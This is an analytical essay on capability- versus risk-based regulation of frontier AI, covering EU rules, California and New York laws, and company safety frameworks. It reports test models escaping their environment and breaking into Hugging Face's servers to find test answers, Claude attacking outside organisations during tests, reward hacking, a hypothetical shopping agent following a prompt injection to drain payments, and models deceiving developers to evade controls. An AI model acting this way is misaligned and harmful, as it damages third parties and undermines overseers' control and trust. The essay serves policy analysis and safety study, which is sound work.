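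- Preparing for an assessment that falls under a listed use.

Suppose a bank uses the same model in two systems. One copies details from loan applications into a standard form, and is probably exempt because this is a narrow procedural task. The other ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay, so it is high-risk. A system with a listed use is never exempt if it profiles people, for example by automatically evaluating their finances or behaviour.

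Buying groceries isn't on the list. A household's payment agent is therefore not high-risk under Annex III, whether it can spend $20 or $10,000.

### From a list of risks to a decision

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a process for identifying the possible risks of models with systemic risk and deciding whether those risks are acceptable. The developer first lists risks that its model could pose, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then writes scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified.

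Next, it gathers evidence from outside the model, such as incident records and forecasts, and tests the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. It uses this evidence and the scenarios to model how harm could occur. Finally, it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Under the Code, the estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

Capability becomes central again when the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. The developer normally sets tiers for each risk, and these tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". Adding propensities and risk estimates is optional. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. A developer can therefore estimate the probability of harm but still base its decision largely on test scores, provided it can justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

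A policy that uses capability tiers must also leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, for weaknesses in the tests, and for safeguards that people get around. Suppose a developer sets a tier at 60% on a test of hacking skill, and its new model scores 53%. If users got the developer's previous model to score ten points higher than the testers did, a similar gain would put the new model above 60%, so the developer would be wise to treat it as having reached the tier.

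A developer that finds the risk unacceptable must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Its report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that. The report also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The Code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so developers propose their own.

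The Code also responds to harm. A developer may have to reassess its whole framework after a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model from another company. The Code also includes a version of marginal risk. Developers don't have to follow its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

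### Catastrophic risk in American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses computing power to decide who is covered. Its line is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

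- Giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. An assessor therefore has to consider what is available from those other sources as well as the model's answers.

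The law requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it assesses whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". As under the EU's Code, the developer has to assess a model's capabilities to meet a duty about risk. The law sets no figure for how probable the harm must be.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

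The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 relied more directly on an estimate of risk. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Later amendments removed that prohibition and aligned the definition of catastrophic risk with California's. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

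Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, takes a similar approach but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These laws are similar partly because they have a common origin. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, relies much more heavily on capability. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. An assessor would have to show that a system has the traits, but not that it is likely to hurt anyone.

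### Capability thresholds at AI companies

The main thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) overlap but aren't the same. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

| Area | Anthropic's threshold | OpenAI's thresholds |
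|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of catastrophic potential and use them | High: gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats |
| New biological or chemical weapons | Replaces the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help |
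| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on well-defended targets |
| AI research | Could replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of automation | High: equals giving every researcher a skilled engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
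| Sabotage by AI | Has enough access, autonomy and skill at subterfuge to make a later catastrophe more likely | No High or Critical threshold, but OpenAI studies related abilities |

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends only partly on capability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", which is an affordance. The same model could be below this threshold as a public chatbot and above it when it helps train its successor.

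OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some abilities against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps many small increases from adding up unnoticed.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it could cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to identify a causal pathway to the harm and measure the capability. The harm must be one that people couldn't cause without frontier AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. If a flaw in a payment agent cost a million households $400 each, the total of $400 million would be less than 1% of the damage the definition requires.

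OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet EU and California law. It covers harmful manipulation, a capability that the Preparedness Framework does not track.

#### Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face

A High rating requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. In effect, testers had to show that the ability was absent before that work could continue as usual. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

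Astra, the first model to receive the Critical rating, was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, so the models that broke in had not received that rating. Serious incidents can therefore involve models below the top threshold if their surroundings let them act. The threshold may still be useful, since Astra might have done more damage.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. The company paused one form of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It isolated risky work from the internet more thoroughly and expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also plans to revise its framework to reflect where models operate as well as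 what they can do.

#### The move towards residual risk

When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer often has to judge the residual risk. For example, after a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold, the company assesses how likely severe harm is with safeguards in place. Anthropic has moved further toward judging residual risk. GovAI explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

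Anthropic now considers a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It publishes a report every three to six months on "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" and on whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, uses capability, propensity and safeguards to argue that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. It argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that the known forms of bad behaviour would cause little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the rest.

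Companies can also revise this kind of assessment in response to events. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for one group of risks from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

Residual risk is closer to what matters to the public, but promises about it are harder to enforce. An outsider with access can check whether a company has installed a particular control, but would find it much harder to check whether an argument about risk is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide whether it is.

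Anthropic also no longer commits to following its strictest recommendations regardless of what competitors do. It reasons that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy places some checks on this argument from marginal risk. Anthropic must still acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

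#### One threshold, two answers

A model can be near or above a capability threshold while its estimated risk remains low. Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met when the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to increase further. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain.

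METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in Anthropic's private report implied progress at 1.97 times the earlier pace. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

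On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Acting on a forecast gives Anthropic more time to prepare, but outsiders can't fully check the decision because some of the forecasts are confidential.

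#### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Version 3, from September 2025, calls for a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a relevant level. A safety case is a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level.

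In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario that led to one. If it would, and safeguards couldn't sufficiently reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta would hold back its release until the risk was moderate. OpenAI credits this framework with influencing how it chooses which capabilities to track.

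### How companies infer risk from ability

Developers need evidence that a model is below a threshold, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how they get it. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one the developer has already judged safe enough. If the older model was acceptable without safeguards and the new one performs worse in all areas, the developer infers that the new one is acceptable too. If the two perform about equally well but the older one needed safeguards to be safe, the developer can use similar safeguards for the new one.

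This inference assumes that risk rises with ability and that nothing else important has changed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that two models may do equally well on general tests while one is better at a narrow, dangerous task. The comparison is also a poor guide to risks that come from mistakes or manipulation. In the scam tests by Wu and colleagues, agents that were almost equally good at legitimate errands differed widely in how often they fell for scams. A company might also give a weaker model far more access than the stronger one had.

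A bottleneck assessment starts with a barrier that experts think prevents most attempts to cause harm, such as laboratory skill. If the model can't help novices past that barrier, the developer infers that the risk is low, even if it shares the model widely. Suppose an attack has four steps that each have a 50% chance of success and a fifth that has a 1% chance. A model that raises the chance for each of the first four to 90% makes the attack about ten times as likely to succeed, but the overall chance is still only about 0.66%.

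Even so, if 10,000 people try, the model raises the expected number of successful attacks from about 6 to about 66. The assessment also depends on whether the experts identified the right barrier, since attackers may find a way around it.

A model that gets novices past the barrier may still pose little risk, because other barriers may remain. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that the developer then add precautionary safeguards or run a threat simulation, in which people attempt a long sequence of steps with and without the model. A simulation doesn't depend on experts having identified the right barrier, but it takes much longer, as the laboratory trial with biology novices showed.

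### One model under three rules

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it in Europe and California. Heron is good at shopping but poor at biology and hacking, and it tends to follow prompt injections. Three million households let it make payments, and a fraudster uses a single hidden instruction to take $400 from each, or $1.2 billion in total.

| Rule | Does it catch Heron? | Reason |
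|---|---|---|
| Article 51 of the EU AI Act | Yes | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if Heron's developer had adopted it | No | Heron is below High in every tracked area, and payments are not one of them |
| California's SB 53 | No | Training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations |

The AI Act covers Heron before any harm occurs because of the size of its training run, although that size indicates little about how vulnerable Heron is to hidden instructions. California's SB 53 doesn't cover Heron, even after a loss above $1 billion. If the developer had used three times as much computing power to train it, Heron would count as a frontier model under that law. Lawyers could then argue about whether payments by a deceived agent would amount to theft if a human had made them.

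If the developer had removed Heron's power to make payments before the fraud, the households would have lost nothing this way. All three answers in the table would have been the same.

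## Should a capability alone be enough to trigger regulation?

The EU's computing-power threshold would cover Heron even if the model had no access to anyone's money. For a shopping agent, that looks like a flaw in the rule. For a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, it may be an advantage, because a regulator who waits for proof of the whole pathway to harm might get it only from an attack. The argument for acting on capability goes roughly like this:

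1. Some of the harms that advanced AI could cause are irreversible.
2. Testers can measure a model's capabilities before release, but the probabilities along a pathway to harm are largely guesswork.
3. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can control who uses the model or keep its safeguards in place.
4. Therefore a dangerous capability should be enough to trigger rules, even if nobody has demonstrated a pathway to harm.

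Different authors support different parts of the case for letting a capability alone trigger regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, stresses irreversible damage, which it argues would help states justify restrictions under the precautionary principle. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. Goemans and colleagues call open-weight models "less amenable to mitigation". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, come closest to endorsing regulation based on capability alone, because they think that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks.

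None of these papers proposes banning a model just because it has a certain ability. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that produce more evidence. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill would go much further by outlawing superintelligent AI.

The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, that acting when there is no danger does less harm than failing to act when there is. Whether that is true depends on what the rule requires.

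### Harms that nobody can undo

Regulators can reasonably wait for harm to occur before acting if the risk is a wrong grocery order, but not if it is a pandemic. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that regulators ask whether a harm would spread quickly and exponentially. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and doubles every three days, a government that takes 30 days to respond will face about 100,000 cases. Three more days of delay will add another 100,000.

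A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster.

The Challenger disaster followed neglected safety warnings. The case therefore supports acting on warnings, which is easier to justify than acting on capability alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise counts simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, alongside observed harm. Regulators can therefore look beyond a capability test score without waiting for people to die.

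Arms control offers a precedent for stricter rules. Jackson and colleagues note that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable regardless of safeguards. But the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose, so a toxic chemical that is illegal in a shell can be legal in a factory. A language model's knowledge of chemistry is more like the chemical than the shell, because it also has both peaceful and harmful uses.

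This premise also applies to only a few abilities, since most losses from a payment agent are reversible or at least affordable. Rules can also be hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

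### Is ability easier to measure than risk?

Another reason to distrust estimates of AI risk, besides the shortage of data, is that neither companies nor governments have all the relevant information. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points.

Even reliable risk estimates wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries, where regulators have decades of accident data. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people still ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000.

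Some opponents of early regulation also think estimates of the probability of harm are guesswork. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that estimating the probability of risk from AGI, or human-level AI, is "not meaningful" because there are no past data. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates. Supporters of early regulation treat the same uncertainty as a reason to act, so we can't settle the disagreement by pointing to the uncertainty alone.

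Capability tests are usually more reliable than risk estimates, but they are sometimes wrong, and their results can be hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic said its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its quick biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons.

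Capability thresholds also don't eliminate guesswork about risk, because whoever sets them has to make assumptions about who would use a capability and what would stop them. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, for example when attackers can't access the model.

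A defender of capability thresholds can reply that it's better to guess at the risk once, in advance, than every time a company has a product to launch. A developer that estimates its own risk just before a release has a strong incentive to produce a low number. But capability thresholds create a similar incentive. GovAI reports that Anthropic was concerned its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Whether regulation uses capability or risk thresholds, someone other than the developer needs to check the result.

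### Published weights and hosted models

The premise about published weights is hard to dispute, but the conclusion also covers models whose weights have not been published. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can respond to a mistake about it by tightening the filters, closing accounts or withdrawing the model, though the mistake may still do serious harm.

Developers can't take back a model's weights once they have published them. This supports a rule requiring developers to assess models with certain abilities before publishing the weights, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to models that stay on the developer's servers.

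One reply is that thieves can steal a model's weights, so the developer loses control without having chosen to publish them. Another is that a developer can lose control of a model's actions while the weights stay where they are, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026. Both replies support stronger security and containment for capable models, which are narrower measures than a ban on having the capability.

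### What restrictions cost

Casper and colleagues collect several statements of the opposing view. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, saying that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to understand AI's marginal risks before departing from existing rules. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence.

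Casper and colleagues answer that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries also called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. They add that five of the 17 researchers had ties to AI or technology companies that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. A better reply is that companies control much of the evidence. If a government must wait for evidence of danger before it can require a company to test its models and report the results, that evidence may never appear.

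That reply works for only some rules. A duty to document tests produces evidence, but a ban on a model mostly prevents anyone from learning how people would have used it. Bommasani and colleagues set their high standard for highly committal policy, and most of what Casper and colleagues want is not highly committal. So the two groups disagree less than their exchange suggests, and the harder dispute is about burdensome restrictions.

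In cybersecurity, restricting a capability can take tools away from defenders. CSIS reports that the AI systems in a US defence agency's competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. An attacker could have used the same skill to break in. If a rule blocks that ability, defenders who comply will lose it, but attackers with other tools will still have it.

### One weedkiller, two verdicts

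Chemical regulators have argued about hazard and risk for decades. In March 2015, the WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer classed the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people and proposed a safe daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

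IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances. Its categories reflect how strong the evidence is, not how many cancers the substance causes, which is why it puts processed meat in the same top category as tobacco smoking. EFSA also has to consider how much of a pesticide people are exposed to. A substance can cause cancer at high doses and still pose a negligible risk at the doses found in food, so IARC's classification and EFSA's safe intake can both be right. In 2016 a joint panel of the WHO and the UN's food agency found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet, which was compatible with IARC's finding for the same reason.

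However, the two agencies also disagreed about the hazard itself, as EFSA judged that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard at all. IARC relied on published studies, including studies of commercial weedkillers that contain other ingredients, while EFSA focused on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished industry studies. EFSA had to address the hazard because EU pesticide law is partly hazard-based. The law normally bars substances that the EU classifies as known or presumed human carcinogens, unless exposure is negligible.

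In some disputes about AI, one assessor describes what a model can do and another describes the risk it poses. The first might find that a model can plan a cyberattack, and the second that the risk is low because only vetted defenders have access. Both findings can be true, because the second doesn't deny that the model has the ability.

The comparison between glyphosate and AI models fails in three ways. Glyphosate has the same chemical properties wherever it is used, while a model can gain abilities after testing from new tools or more computing power. Toxicologists can measure a dose of glyphosate in milligrams per kilogram, but access to a model has no equivalent measure. Unlike glyphosate, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and it can act on its surroundings during the test.

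### Harm before release

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during such a test. OpenAI (2026) was measuring how well its models could carry out advanced cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to find the upper limit of their abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

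*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the technical report OpenAI published in August. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's own staff and software detected and stopped the intrusion.

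No customer had used the prototype, so a rule that applies only to released products would not have covered it. This strongly supports assessing models before release, and it refutes a common reason for waiting, that a model can't hurt outsiders while it is still in the laboratory.

The incident offers weaker support for regulating on capability alone. The models needed the skill to break in, but they also had a route out of the test environment, reduced safeguards and a tendency to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the break-in to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". According to Constantin, OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. An equally skilled model without a tendency to cheat might have failed the test instead of breaking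 in.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw models reaching the internet, and on 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. So a rule requiring developers to stop and investigate after an escape might have prevented the break-in without any capability threshold.

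The incident also shows a problem with capability thresholds, which depend on tests like this one. Strong containment comes too late if the developer adds it only after the test reveals a dangerous ability. The developer therefore has to forecast what the model might be able to do, based on its training and on earlier models, and contain the test accordingly. The argument for precaution is strongest here, because isolating a test takes some research time but doesn't deprive anyone of a useful product.

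#### Does the AI Act apply to a test?

In October 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI for information. It also asked Anthropic, because Anthropic's Claude had also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, cites the Act's exemption for "any research, testing or development activity" before a model reaches the market or enters service. In its reading, the Act can apply once a company uses a system internally, but not to the research that precedes any use. Stanciuc describes a possible way around the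 exemption, which is to treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment.

The boundary between research and use is also unclear. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a company could use a system in its daily operations and still call it research. A capability trigger would avoid this problem only if it applied to models in the laboratory. A lower threshold for released models would have made no difference to Hugging Face.

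#### The defenders' side

Restrictions on AI models hindered the response to the Hugging Face breach. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that guardrails on commercial models prompted analysts to switch to a Chinese model. According to CSIS, AI helped Hugging Face reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Simon Willison, a software developer, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

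The attacking models had reduced safeguards, while the defenders' commercial tools had full ones. This supports giving vetted defenders better access, as OpenAI later did for Hugging Face. It is a weaker argument for giving everyone the same access, because a public release would also have helped people who want to break in.

### Harm without exceptional ability

Other harms do not require a breakthrough in capability. "Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images, only need to edit a picture convincingly, and many image models can do that. According to the European Commission, an EU ban on these apps began to apply in December 2026. The ban depends on what an app is for, so it can cover a small, old model and exclude a far more capable one.

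The harms that US states allege in their lawsuits against OpenAI also involve ordinary abilities. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

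If these claims are true, the harm came from holding a fluent conversation, which every popular chatbot can do. A test for weapons knowledge or hacking would not have detected that risk. The number of users matters more than exceptional skill. Bengio and colleagues say at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. At that scale, even if conversations seriously harmed only one user in a million each week, at least 700 people would be harmed weekly.

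In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that new rules should concentrate on abilities that let people do what was previously impossible or limited to a few. He accepts that harms such as deepfakes exist, but he sees deepfakes as an old problem that has grown and would leave such harms mostly to existing law. He argues that broad AI rules for them would burden small companies that can't afford compliance departments.

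Frazier has a point about the states' suits, since a government doesn't need a special AI law to sue a company for misleading its customers. But the suits come after people have been hurt. And making an old harm much easier to inflict can change who suffers it, as it has with fake nude images. EU lawmakers evidently thought existing law wasn't enough.

It's also hard to say what counts as a leap. Frazier treats AI's ability to infer a pregnancy from someone's shopping as a new kind of threat to privacy, but admits that reasonable people might call it an intensification of an old one. Nudification could likewise be seen as a new threat or an intensification of an old one.

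Serious harm therefore doesn't require an exceptional capability, and a regulator who relied on capability triggers alone would miss much of the harm that AI is already doing. This doesn't refute the argument for those triggers, which was only about catastrophes.

### Scrutiny first, restrictions later

As a compromise, regulators could scrutinize a model more closely based on its capabilities, but decide whether to restrict it based on its risk. Koessler and colleagues propose something similar. They would use computing power to pick out models that deserve attention, then require extra safety measures for those with certain capabilities. Ideally, they would use risk estimates to determine which measures are necessary. Because these estimates are still unreliable, for now they would use them mainly to help set the capability thresholds, and otherwise only as one consideration among several.

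The compromise is attractive because assessing a model usually costs less than forbidding it. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and withholding a model would prevent it but lose $1 billion in benefits. Withholding the model is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 100. Suppose also that a thorough assessment costs $10 million, catches a dangerous model half the time and never blocks a safe one. The assessment is worthwhile if the probability is above about 1 in 5,000.

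If the assessment also wrongly stops one safe model in 20, that figure rises to about 1 in 800. False alarms then cost an expected $50 million per safe model assessed, five times the price of the assessment. Scrutiny is therefore inexpensive only if an unclear result doesn't automatically lead to a ban.

Basing regulation on risk estimates also has practical drawbacks. Koessler and colleagues warn that regulators would need a lot of expertise to check companies' estimates, and might have to make their own. Trials with people are slow enough that more powerful models may come out before the results do, and developers have to decide how to handle their current models in the meantime. Anthropic's experience suggests that they can use temporary safeguards while they wait. It introduced stricter protections in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary, and later found the cost reasonable.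 But it doubts that it could afford the much stronger security it once planned for more capable models unless other companies did the same.

A risk standard can also allow for rough estimates. Koessler and colleagues describe how British nuclear regulators use two thresholds for a member of the public's yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and still lead to the same duty. With a single threshold, an error of that size could reverse the decision.

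#### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is poor, whether a model is released depends mostly on who has the burden of proof. It will usually be released if a regulator must show that it is dangerous, and usually be held back if the developer must show that it is safe. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* notes that precautionary rules often put the burden on whoever wants to take the risk, and that critics think this gives up too many of the benefits of new technology.

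When California lists a chemical as a carcinogen, that hazard is normally enough to require businesses to warn people who are exposed, unless they can show that the exposure is too low to pose a significant risk. The state listed glyphosate in 2017 because of IARC's classification. It set the threshold for a warning at 1,100 micrograms a day. Federal courts nevertheless blocked the glyphosate warning, partly because scientists disagreed about whether the chemical causes cancer.

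It makes sense to ask AI developers and governments each for the evidence they can get. A developer can show what its model does in tests, which safeguards are in place and how customers use it. A government is better placed to judge how many people might attempt an attack and how well the country could withstand it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people assess different steps of a pathway to harm, so that no one person can steer the total toward the result they want.

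The burden of proof should also depend on how the developer plans to release the model. A developer that wants to publish the weights of a model that might help people make biological weapons should have to show that the risk is acceptable, because nobody can reverse the release. If it wants to offer the same model only to vetted customers on its own servers, temporary safeguards and close monitoring may be enough until there is more evidence. A regulator that wants to block that access too should have to explain what harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.
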